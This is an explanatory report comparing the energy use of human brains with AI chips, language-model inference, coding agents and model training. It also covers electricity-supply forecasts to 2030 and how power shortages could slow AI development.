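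*Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the brain's energy use should be judged against the energy needed to move signals, not the Landauer limit for erasing bits. Brains and chips both use much of their energy moving signals, and sending a bit reliably along a wire takes more energy the further it goes. The post models a wire as a row of small tiles that each use energy to pass the bit on. By that standard, the brain is close to the best that a machine of its kind could do. Its energy use can therefore be billions of times above the limit for erasing a bit and still be hard to improve on, provided that a competing machine has to send signals over the same distances, which one with a different layout might not.

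How much chips can improve matters more for planning. Carlsmith reports that digital computers use 10⁵ to 10⁶ times the Landauer limit for each bit they erase, and that engineers expect progress to level off between 10³ and 10⁵ times the limit. Those ranges allow for anything from almost no improvement to a thousandfold one. A thirtyfold improvement, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, would bring a 1-kilowatt machine down to about 33 watts. Other sources put chips anywhere from 10⁴ to 10⁸ times above the limit, partly because some count only the switching of a transistor and others count everything a computer does.

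### What the electricity would cost

A machine can be far less efficient than a brain and still be worth running, because electricity is cheap compared with skilled labour. A computer that draws 10,000 times the brain's power uses 200 kilowatts. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, that costs $20 an hour, less than many professionals earn.

| Estimate | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at Sharma's efficiency | 1 kW | $0.10 |
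| 10,000 times the brain's power | 200 kW | $20 |
| Boahen | 10 MW | $1,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s at Sharma's efficiency | 1 GW | $100,000 |
| Krauss | 10 TW | $1 billion |
| Stiefel and Coggan, corrected | 240 TW | $24 billion |

The last two rows are only illustrative, since nobody could buy that much electricity at any price. To compete with a worker who costs $25 an hour, a machine must draw less than 250 kilowatts, even if electricity is its only cost. At Sharma's efficiency, 250 kilowatts supports 2.5×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above the top of Carlsmith's main range. Electricity would therefore make human-level AI uneconomic only if a mind needs more computing than Carlsmith thinks likely, or if real systems do much less computing per joule than Sharma's figure.

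The chips in a 200-kilowatt machine would cost far more than its electricity, so the hardware would become unaffordable long before the power did. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 200 kilowatts is enough to run about 285 of them. At $3 an hour each, they would cost about $860 an hour to rent.

The calculation also assumes a connection to the grid. A robot with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery could run a 200-kilowatt computer for only 36 seconds, so it would need a remote computer or one that uses far less power.

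## Measured energy: AI systems, brain-inspired chips and people

Researchers and companies have measured how much electricity today's AI systems use for particular jobs, but nobody has a human-level machine to measure. A language model that serves many people at once already uses less energy per word than a human brain. An agent that works through a long task may use less energy than a person or many times more, depending mainly on how it runs and what the measurement includes.

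### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compared the energy that people and language models use per word. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 20 × 60 ÷ 200 = 6 joules per word. For the models, he took the energy per token of 12 language models from ML.Energy, a public benchmark run from the University of Michigan, and assumed two tokens per word. On Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, the models used clearly less energy per word than people do.

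*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later round of the benchmark, measured 0.15 joules per token for Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized open model, when one B200 was serving as many chat users as it could handle. That is 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the brain's figure.

The comparison is rough on both sides. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole brain, including the parts busy with other things, because a person can't switch them off. Counting the rest of the body too would raise the human figure to 30 joules per word. The benchmark measures only the AI chips and leaves out the computers and cooling around them. People also produce words faster by talking than by writing. Someone who takes two hours to write 1,000 words uses 144 joules of brain energy per word.

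Models that reason before they answer lose much of their advantage, because they write thousands of tokens that the user may never read. When Chung and colleagues gave the same Qwen model difficult problems to reason through, it used 2,192 joules per answer, 23 times as much as for a chat reply.

### Serving many people at once

When a data centre fetches each parameter once and uses it for many people's requests, engineers call it batching. Olin-Ammentorp describes its effect with a simple formula:

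energy per token = m + k ÷ b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy the whole batch shares, mostly for fetching parameters, and m is the energy each request adds. If k were 10 joules and m were 0.2 joules, a batch of one request would use 10.2 joules per token, and a batch of 100 would use 0.3 joules per token.

A server can use far less energy per token when it handles many requests at once. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a server with two recent Nvidia chips. The server drew about 1,400 watts whether it handled one request or many, but it produced about 48 tokens a second with one request at a time and 1,494 under a heavy load of chat requests. The energy per token therefore fell from about 30 joules to 0.92.

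| Who or what produces the words | What is counted | Energy per word |
|---|---|---|
| Person talking | Brain | 6 J |
| Person talking | Whole body | 30 J |
| 27-billion-parameter model, many users | Whole server | 1.8 J |
| The same model, one user | Whole server | 60 J |
| 12-billion-parameter model on a small device, one user | Whole circuit board | 7 J |

The same model on the same server uses less than a third of the brain's energy per word when it serves many users at once, but ten times the brain's energy when it serves only one. That server is a poor choice for a single user because its large processors and fans draw hundreds of watts however little the model writes. The last row comes from *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026), which reports 943 joules for a 256-token reply on a small board of the kind used in robots. That model is smaller and less capable, but it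 nearly matches the brain's energy per word without batching.

A brain doesn't need batching because each synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes of information, while the largest of the 170 AI processors he surveyed holds 288 gigabytes. The processors catch up on energy only when each movement of data serves many users, which isn't possible for a machine working alone.

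Even in a data centre, batch size is limited because larger batches slow each reply and every request takes up some of the chip's memory. Chung and colleagues could fit 512 chats at once on their B200 but only 128 of the longer reasoning problems, which is partly why reasoning uses so much energy.

### From a chat reply to a software repair

Published figures for the energy used by one AI request vary by a factor of more than 10,000. They differ partly because some requests involve more work than others, and partly because some researchers counted more of the equipment.

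Google has published the most complete energy figure of any company that runs a large AI service. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the accompanying processors and memory 0.06, idle machines kept in reserve 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. Counting only the chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The 0.24 figure excludes training, the user's own device and the internet connection.

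To calculate its median, Google ranked its models by their average energy per prompt, found the model that handled the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. A minority of long or inefficiently served prompts use far more energy, so the mean across all prompts would be higher, though outsiders can't check either figure.

Benchmarks are easier to check but cover less of the equipment. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, explain that they measure only the chips because the rest of the equipment varies from site to site. They also found that assuming a chip always draws its rated power can overestimate its energy use by a factor of up to 4.1. Ignoring batching causes larger errors. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in the Microsoft study *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, calculate that some widely quoted figures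 were 4 to 20 times too high for this reason.

Agents use more energy because they call a model many times for one task. Two teams measured agents' energy use on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software, with tests that check each repair. *Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) counted only the energy the chip used above its idle level. Luo and colleagues measured the energy used by their whole server on 50 of the tasks.

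| Request | What is counted | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply, average of many models (Chung and colleagues, 2026) | Chips | 0.05 Wh |
| Median Gemini text prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | Data centre | 0.24 Wh |
| Reasoning problem, average of many models (Chung and colleagues, 2026) | Chips | 1.3 Wh |
| Long reasoning query (Oviedo and colleagues) | Data centre, estimated | 3.9 Wh |
| Software repair, 27-billion-parameter model (Cho and colleagues) | Chip, above idle | 16 Wh |
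| Competition mathematics problem (Luo and colleagues) | Server, one request at a time | 87 Wh |
| Software repair, 27-billion-parameter model (Luo and colleagues) | Server, one request at a time | 830 Wh |

The two figures for software repair differ by a factor of 52, although both teams used 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Luo and colleagues' agent wrote about 51,000 tokens per task, compared with 15,400 for Cho and colleagues' agent, which accounts for a factor of 3.3. Luo and colleagues' agent also used about 16 times as much energy per token. About 44% of the energy Luo and colleagues measured went to parts other than the AI chips, and their server kept drawing power while the agent waited for software tests to finish. Their chips were also slower and stored the model's parameters at higher precision. Neither figure is wrong, but quoting one without saying what energy it includes could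 mislead readers by a factor of 50.

### An agent's working day

In an eight-hour day, a 20-watt brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours and a 100-watt body uses 0.8. To compare this with an AI agent's energy use, suppose that each software repair would take a skilled programmer half an hour, or 16 repairs a day.

Cho and colleagues estimated how much energy each type of token takes. Output tokens are the ones the model writes, new input is text it reads for the first time, and cached input is text it has already processed and keeps in memory. For one repair by a single agent, the calculation is:

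- New input: 100,000 tokens × 0.034 J = 3.4 kJ
- Cached input: 2.59 million tokens × 0.002 J = 5.3 kJ
- Output: 15,400 tokens × 3.5 J = 54 kJ

The total is about 63 kilojoules, close to the 57 measured directly. Output makes up 0.6% of the tokens but 86% of the energy, so the total number of tokens is a poor guide to energy use. One system of several cooperating agents used 40% fewer tokens than the single agent but twice as much energy, because it produced more output.

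At the measured 16 watt-hours per repair, a day's work of 16 repairs takes 0.26 kilowatt-hours for the chip alone. Judging by Google's measurements, including the rest of the data centre multiplies this by about 1.7, to 0.44 kilowatt-hours. That is more than a brain uses in a working day and about half of what a body uses. With Luo and colleagues' server, the same repairs would take 13 kilowatt-hours, about 17 times what the body uses.

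These are fairly small models. The companies behind the leading models don't publish energy figures for agents, so users have had to estimate their own. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) gives an estimate of 1.3 kilowatt-hours on a typical day for a software developer who often runs two or three copies of Anthropic's Claude Code at once. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, estimated his own use at 3.0 kilowatt-hours a day. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens.

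If these estimates are right, Hausfather's agents would have to do the work of nearly four people, and Couch's the work of about one and a half, to match the human body's energy use per unit of work. Neither man measured how much work his agents saved.

Both estimates depend heavily on the energy of cached tokens, which nobody outside the companies knows. Couch started from Epoch AI's estimate of the energy for a very long query to an older OpenAI model, then assumed that the energy of each type of token is proportional to its price. Hausfather's central estimate uses the same price ratio for cached tokens. Cho and colleagues' measurements suggest that prices are a poor guide:

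| Type of token | Couch's assumption, per million | Cho and colleagues' measurement, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,950 Wh | 980 Wh |
| New input | 390 Wh | 9.4 Wh |
| Cached input | 39 Wh | 0.6 Wh |

The figures for output are within a factor of two of each other, but those for cached input differ by a factor of almost 70, and 96% of Hausfather's tokens were cached. At Cho and colleagues' rates, his eight weeks of use would have taken 15 kilowatt-hours rather than 170, or about 0.3 kilowatt-hours a day. That is surely too low, because Claude is probably a much larger model and the rates count only the energy used by the chip. But it suggests that the estimate of 3.0 kilowatt-hours a day could be several times too high.

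One check supports figures like Couch's. He used about 75 watt-hours per dollar of tokens. If all of Anthropic's customers used energy at that rate, the company would have needed about 85 megawatts to run its models, based on its revenue at the time of roughly $10 billion a year. Josh You of Epoch AI had separately estimated more than 80 megawatts. The two figures would also agree if Couch's estimate were too high for cached tokens and too low for other things, and the errors cancelled out.

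The person's side of the comparison is incomplete too. A laptop that draws 50 watts uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours in a working day, more than twice as much as its user's brain. Offices, commuting and growing food also take energy.

### Failed attempts and human checking

The energy an AI agent uses per solved task includes the runs that fail. *AgentStop* (2026) tested a small coding agent that runs on a consumer computer and solved 18.8% of the SWE-bench tasks. A failed run used about 3 watt-hours. If successful runs used about the same, each solved task took an average of 5.3 runs and 16 watt-hours, compared with the 10 watt-hours a brain uses in half an hour. The tasks the agent solved were probably also the easier ones, which a person might finish in less than half an hour.

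Failed runs can use more energy than successful ones, because a stuck agent may keep trying until it runs out of time or tokens. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a failing run used between 0.94 and 2.9 times as much energy as a passing one. If half of all runs fail and each failure uses twice as much energy as a success, the average energy per solved task, including failures, is three times that of a successful run.

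In the benchmarks, automatic tests detect failures, but in most work a person has to check the results. Suppose an agent uses 27 watt-hours on a repair, counting the whole data centre, and a person checks it for ten minutes. The person's body uses 17 watt-hours in that time, so the total is 44, slightly below the 50 the person would have used to do the repair alone. If the agent fails a third of the time and the person then has to do the repair, the average rises to 61.

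Hausfather ran into this problem when he estimated his own energy use. He had Claude add up his tokens, and it counted every token twice because the log files were stored in two places. He noticed only because the total looked too high.

This way of counting treats a person's energy as something a machine could save. But someone whose work takes 20 minutes less still uses about as much energy that day. The agent's electricity adds to the world's energy use, unless the agent also lets people switch off computers or heat fewer offices. Comparing energy per task can show which worker is more efficient, but not whether using AI reduces total energy use.

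*Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025) estimated that solving problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, with a language model's help used 20 to 44 times as much energy as solving them by hand, with an average of 33. The estimate for AI included the time a person spent giving hints and filling in what the model had left out.

That result is sensitive to the energy assumed for each query. If the study's figure were 4 to 20 times too high, as Oviedo and colleagues found elsewhere, the average ratio could fall from 33 to between about 2 and 8. The ratio also may not apply to ordinary programming, because competition problems are short puzzles that skilled people solve quickly.

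### Training a model and raising a person

All these figures leave out the energy it took to produce the worker. A body that runs at 100 watts for 25 years uses 22 megawatt-hours. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that this is about enough to train a language model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Larger models take far more energy to train. *Learn to Code Sustainably* (2024) cites training figures of 20 to more than 1,200 megawatt-hours for large language models of the GPT-3 period, equal to between 1 and 55 human upbringings. Leading companies don't report training energy for their newest models. Sharma's estimate for one of the largest training runs of 2026 is 3×10¹⁴ joules (83,000 megawatt-hours), or about 3,800 upbringings. This excludes the experiments and abandoned models that came before the run.

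But a trained model can work for millions of people at once. If it answers a billion queries a day for a year, the 83,000 megawatt-hours used to train it add 0.23 watt-hours to each query, which would roughly double the energy of a typical Gemini prompt. At only ten million queries a day, training adds 23 watt-hours to each, nearly all of the energy used per query.

The energy used in a person's upbringing can be spread out in the same way. Over a 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year, 22 megawatt-hours come to 275 watt-hours per hour worked, which raises the energy for an eight-hour day from 0.8 to 3.0 kilowatt-hours. To match people on this measure, a model replaced after one year would have to do as much work in that year as about 150,000 people. The most widely used models may well do so, but an unpopular model that took as much energy to train would not.

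Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a simpler version of this comparison in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Asked about the energy needed to train AI, he said that training a human also takes a lot of energy, about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient* reports that he thought it unfair to compare training a model with a person answering a single question. He also mentioned the long evolution that produced people, Tom's Hardware reports.

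Altman is right that training should be compared with training, and answering with answering. But his example doesn't show that AI is efficient to train. A person using 100 watts for twenty years consumes 17.5 megawatt-hours, and Sharma's estimate for a large training run is almost 5,000 times that. The comparison can favour AI only if the training energy is divided among a very large number of uses, which his remark didn't do.

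Counting evolution doesn't help his case much either. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so if the energy used in human evolution and upbringing counts toward a person's answer, it also counts toward a model's.

The remark drew criticism from business leaders and environmental campaigners. *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), an essay reposted by Kritik Bakış, called it a calculated position common in the AI industry and said Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made a similar analogy a week earlier. The moral objection is that people don't raise children to have questions answered, so a child's food isn't energy spent on producing answers. The practical objection is that children will eat whether or not anyone trains another model, while the electricity for training is a new demand that a company chooses to create.

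People also get more from their training energy because they keep learning on the job with almost no extra energy and can use a new fact immediately. Olin-Ammentorp points out that nobody has found a way for a large language model to update itself with so little energy, so companies still train models by adjusting all their parameters on enormous amounts of data.

### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips, like the brain, keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and their artificial neurons send signals only when their input triggers one. In principle, this saves most of the energy used to move data, so a chip could be efficient without batching.

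| System | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's TrueNorth chip (2014) | 1 million | 256 million | About 0.07 W |
| Intel's Hala Point (2024) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2,600 W |
| Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey (2025) | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 W |
| Human brain | About 100 billion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion | 12 to 20 W |

TrueNorth could do the narrow task of picking out people, cyclists and vehicles in a video while drawing less than a tenth of a watt. The larger machines are research systems. Scientists at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States use Hala Point to study brain-like computing, and Zhejiang University says that Darwin Monkey has run a language model and simulated animal brains of several sizes.

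Intel reported that Hala Point could perform up to 15 trillion operations per joule when running a conventional type of neural network without batching. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, and finds that most of the 170 AI processors he surveyed fall below that range. By this measure, Hala Point is about as efficient as a brain. But Intel's test network processed random noise, so the test measured the hardware's efficiency without showing that it could do anything useful.

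Neuron counts are an even weaker guide to ability. Intel compared Hala Point's count with an owl's, but nobody has shown that the machine can hunt, navigate or learn as an owl does. The count is how many neurons the hardware can hold, and they do nothing until someone trains or programs them. African elephants can't do most of what people do, even though they have about 257 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a person.

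Counting neurons also leaves out the connections between them, called synapses. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron, and the brain has at least 1,000. Hala Point would use about 230 kilowatts if it were scaled up to the brain's 100 billion neurons, but 2 to 20 megawatts if it were scaled up to the brain's number of synapses. Neither figure estimates the power human-level AI would need, because nobody knows how to make a machine of this kind, at any size, think like a person.

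Olin-Ammentorp doubts that neuromorphic research should aim mainly at more efficient arithmetic, since the makers of ordinary AI chips are already making rapid progress on that. He sees more promise in dense, cheap memory built into the processor, and in chips that can learn while they work. Both would help most in machines outside data centres, which often have only one user.

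## Electricity supply and the pace of AI development

The earliest dates for human-level AI assume that companies can keep adding computing power at the recent pace. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls this growth the key to AI progress. Every added chip needs electricity, so a power shortage could push those dates back even if each machine is efficient enough to be worth running.

### From computing to power

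The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit, worked with Epoch AI to forecast how much power the largest training runs will need. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) combines three growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

A company that trains a model for twice as long needs only half as many chips, and so half the power, for the same amount of computing. In EPRI's example, each year compute grows fourfold, chips do 40% more operations per joule, and training runs last 26% longer. Power then grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.40 × 1.26), or 2.27, a year, which is close to the measured trend.

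| Growth per year | Past trend | EPRI's forecast to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9-fold |
| Operations per joule | 26 to 40% | 33 to 52% |
| Length of training runs | 26 to 50% | 10 to 20% |
| Power of the largest runs | 2.2-fold | 2.2 to 2.9-fold |

EPRI expects the power used to train AI models to grow faster than before, mainly because training runs can't keep getting longer. Many already last about 100 days. If a run lasts longer than 14 or 15 months, a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish at the same time with a better model.

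The trend line for the power used by the largest training runs was at about 80 megawatts at the start of 2025. At EPRI's growth rates, it would reach 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The middle rate, 2.6-fold a year, gives about 9.5 gigawatts in 2030.

The three growth rates affect one another, which is the weak point of this method. If training runs stop getting longer, companies may accept slower growth in compute instead of building bigger clusters. If chips become more efficient, companies may train larger models instead of saving power. EPRI therefore also extends the past trend in power directly, which gives the low end of its range. In a separate dataset of AI supercomputers, power grew only 1.95-fold a year. At that rate, from the same starting point, power would reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2030.

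### How much more efficient chips can get

Chip efficiency can't improve forever. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the limit for conventional chips by adding up the two main uses of energy in an operation:

energy per operation = energy per transistor switch × number of switches + energy to charge the wires

One estimate is that a very efficient chip would use between 3×10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. The low end is several times the Landauer limit, because a transistor operating at that limit would make too many errors. An operation on 4-bit numbers would take 30 to 3,000 switches. The wires also lose energy every time the chip charges and discharges them, and may use more than the transistors do.

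Combining these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so 16-bit operations would reach a sixteenth of that, or 2.9×10¹⁴ per joule. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4×10¹² per joule, so efficiency could improve 207-fold. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, so the remaining improvement could be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

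At 33% a year, a 207-fold improvement would take about 19 years, so the limit is unlikely to stop progress before 2030, though gains could slow well before chips reach it. A chip at the limit could do 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 3.4 watts, less than a brain uses. But this figure mostly leaves out the energy to fetch data from main memory, so a complete computer would need more. The estimate also excludes reversible computing, optical links and chips that compute inside their memory, any of which might be more efficient.

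Computing with lower-precision numbers also improves efficiency, but the gain is limited. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, at the same rated power. EPRI's top rate of 52% a year combines the 33% from better chips with one such doubling spread over five years. Training may work less well at lower precision, so companies may not get the full doubling. They also can't halve the number of bits many more times, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values.

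### The largest training run of 2030

An earlier Epoch AI forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with a total power capacity of 27 megawatts. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest training run of 2030 would use 2×10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Llama. The forecast assumes that chips would be four times as efficient, that using 8-bit numbers would double their efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Power would then rise about 200-fold (5,000 ÷ 24), to roughly 6 gigawatts.

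Epoch AI also estimated the largest run that each possible bottleneck would allow by 2030:

| Bottleneck | Largest training run |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several American sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² FLOP |
| Delays within the computation | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

The last row accounts for the many steps a network has to carry out one after another, however many chips work on each step. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first constraint on larger runs, followed by chips.

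The estimate for a training run spread across several sites depends on how much of the country's capacity one company can get. Epoch AI projected that American data centres would have 90 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, with 30 gigawatts left for AI after other uses. It guessed that the largest company would control a third of that and could devote 80% of its share to one run, which gives 8 gigawatts. Allowing for uncertainty about growth and current capacity, the range is 2 to 45 gigawatts.

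A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be 20 times Cotra's lifetime anchor but only a five-hundredth of her lowest anchor for training a brain-sized network. Her anchors assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, such a run in 2030 would be equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP by 2020 standards. That exceeds her anchor for a brain-sized network that gets quick feedback, and is about a third of her anchor for one that gets feedback after hours or days. On her assumptions, 6 gigawatts might therefore be enough to train transformative AI, if someone had the right data and training methods.

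### One site and its brain-equivalents

xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026. Epoch AI put its capacity at about 946 megawatts, nearly enough for the largest training run in 2028 under EPRI's low forecast. xAI could use some of that capacity to serve customers or train smaller models instead.

Sharma's assumptions imply 10 kilowatts per brain-equivalent, so 946 megawatts would support about 95,000 brain-equivalents. The same power would supply 47 million human brains at 20 watts each.

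The smaller number depends on how much computing a brain does. Across Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain, it could be anywhere from 95 million down to 9,500. It also depends on Sharma's efficiency of 10¹² FLOP per joule, which is generous for older chips. According to EPRI, xAI trained Grok 3 with about 4×10²⁶ FLOP on a 150-megawatt cluster, in perhaps 120 days. That works out at 2.6×10¹¹ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a site the size of Colossus 2 would provide about 25,000 brain-equivalents.

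The larger number compares only electricity use, regardless of what the building uses the electricity for, and neither number is a count of minds or workers.

### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Consumption at data centres built mainly for AI rose 50%. Total world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

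The IEA has revised its 2030 projection only slightly. *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (The Star, 2025) gives the April 2025 figure, and *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) gives the latest, from the IEA's World Energy Outlook. The 2025 and 2030 shares use world totals of 28,200 and 33,600 terawatt-hours from *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* (Down To Earth).

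| | Electricity used | Average power | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 TWh | 47 GW | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW | 1.7% |
| 2030, as projected in April 2025 | 945 TWh | 108 GW | 2.8% |
| 2030, as projected in the 2026 update | 950 TWh | 108 GW | 2.8% |
| 2030, World Energy Outlook 2026 | 1,000 TWh | 114 GW | 3.0% |

Even the latest projection implies slightly slower growth than the 17% recorded in 2025. If consumption kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 1,060 terawatt-hours in 2030. The IEA attributes its caution partly to shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Its projection is a scenario based on governments' stated policies rather than a forecast with a probability attached.

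TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish news report, says the IEA based its estimates on shipments of AI servers and used satellite images to follow construction at 93 large AI sites. The sites' combined capacity had grown tenfold in 24 months, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete. Data centres of all kinds had a capacity of 120 gigawatts, and the IEA expects companies to add another 120 by 2030. Capacity is roughly twice average use because few sites run at full power all the time.

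Forecasts for AI alone vary more. EPRI extrapolated from chip production and company spending to estimate 60 to 140 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2030. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* describes more than 100 gigawatts as plausible, with about half of it in the United States. The research organisation RAND assumed that chip supply would keep growing exponentially and projected up to 327 gigawatts, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). This projection now looks much too high, because it exceeds the 240 gigawatts the IEA expects for all data centres.

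### Queues, turbines and money

The IEA expects world electricity demand to grow by 1,100 terawatt-hours each year until 2030, with data centres accounting for about 100 of those. Generating enough electricity worldwide is therefore less of a problem than delivering gigawatts to a particular place within a year or two.

Constraints on building data centres in the United States matter most for the largest models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are making construction there harder. According to Asianet Newsable, the power needs of planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceed the peak demand that local grids can support.

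Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large electricity users are waiting for a grid connection. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) takes this figure from the IEA, which also calculates that annual grid spending, now $400 billion, has to rise by about half. The queue overstates demand for new connections, though, because developers won't build everything they propose.

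Many American developers plan to avoid the queue for grid connections by burning gas. By August 2026, they had plans for about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants linked to data centres, according to TRT Haber. Far less is likely to be ready soon. Using satellite images, the IEA found that only about a fifth of American on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

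On-site power also takes more equipment than a grid connection. A data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in load, so the plant's capacity has to exceed the site's demand by 30 to 70%. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up, so building a private plant isn't necessarily faster than waiting for a grid connection.

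Electricity may not be the tightest constraint. In 2026 the IEA reported a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use and expected it to last at least until the end of 2027, so a company with a finished building and a working grid connection may still have to wait for chips. However, PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's view that companies could probably get the chips and money they need but might run short of power.

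A shortage of money could also slow AI development. Five technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend 75% more in 2026. They can no longer fund data-centre construction alone, so it depends on lenders and investors, who could lose confidence within months. EPRI says that the cost of the leading training clusters has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and that one of xAI's cost about $7 billion. After five more years at that rate, a leading cluster would cost around $560 billion. EPRI expects fourfold annual growth in compute to end by the 2030s unless AI transforms the economy first.

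### Ways around the grid

The price of electricity is unlikely to stop data center construction. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that an H100, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023, would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Tripling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost of the chip and its electricity by less than a fifth. Companies can therefore afford expensive power if it lets them start sooner.

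AI developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Google trained its Gemini models in data centres in different metropolitan areas, and has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. The sites have to exchange updates to the model throughout training, which takes a lot of fibre-optic cable and becomes less efficient over long distances. This helps when a local grid has no spare capacity, but it doesn't reduce the total power or number of chips needed.

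Inference is easier to move, because each request is separate and can run wherever power is available. The IEA suggests grid operators could connect data centres sooner if their owners agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. Batteries would make this easier, and the IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

Companies can also pay for new power stations, given enough notice. Epoch AI estimated that a large expansion using gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to build. Projects approved in 2026 would deliver power between 2029 and 2031, too late for the earliest AI forecasts but soon enough for most of the others.

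The construction figures from 2026 suggest that the lower part of EPRI's range is achievable. If one company can devote 26% of the available AI capacity to a training run, as Epoch AI assumed, a 4-gigawatt run needs about 15 gigawatts of AI data centres and a 16-gigawatt run needs about 62. The 93 sites on the IEA's list already had a combined 17 gigawatts, though they were spread across several countries and many owners. Even when complete, they would fall short of 62 gigawatts.

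### How much a shortage would delay AI

A temporary electricity shortage would have a fairly small effect. If the largest training run of 2030 got only a quarter of the power its developers wanted, it could do only a quarter of the computing. At the past rate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, better algorithms would make up the shortfall in about 15 months.

A permanent ceiling on power would slow progress more. If power stopped growing, better chips and longer training runs could still increase training compute by about 1.5-fold a year, based on EPRI's annual growth rates of 33% for chips and 15% for run length. Including better algorithms, effective compute would grow 4.6-fold a year instead of 12.6-fold, so progress that would have taken three years would take five. If METR's time horizon grows in step with effective compute, a doubling time of four months would lengthen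 to nearly seven.

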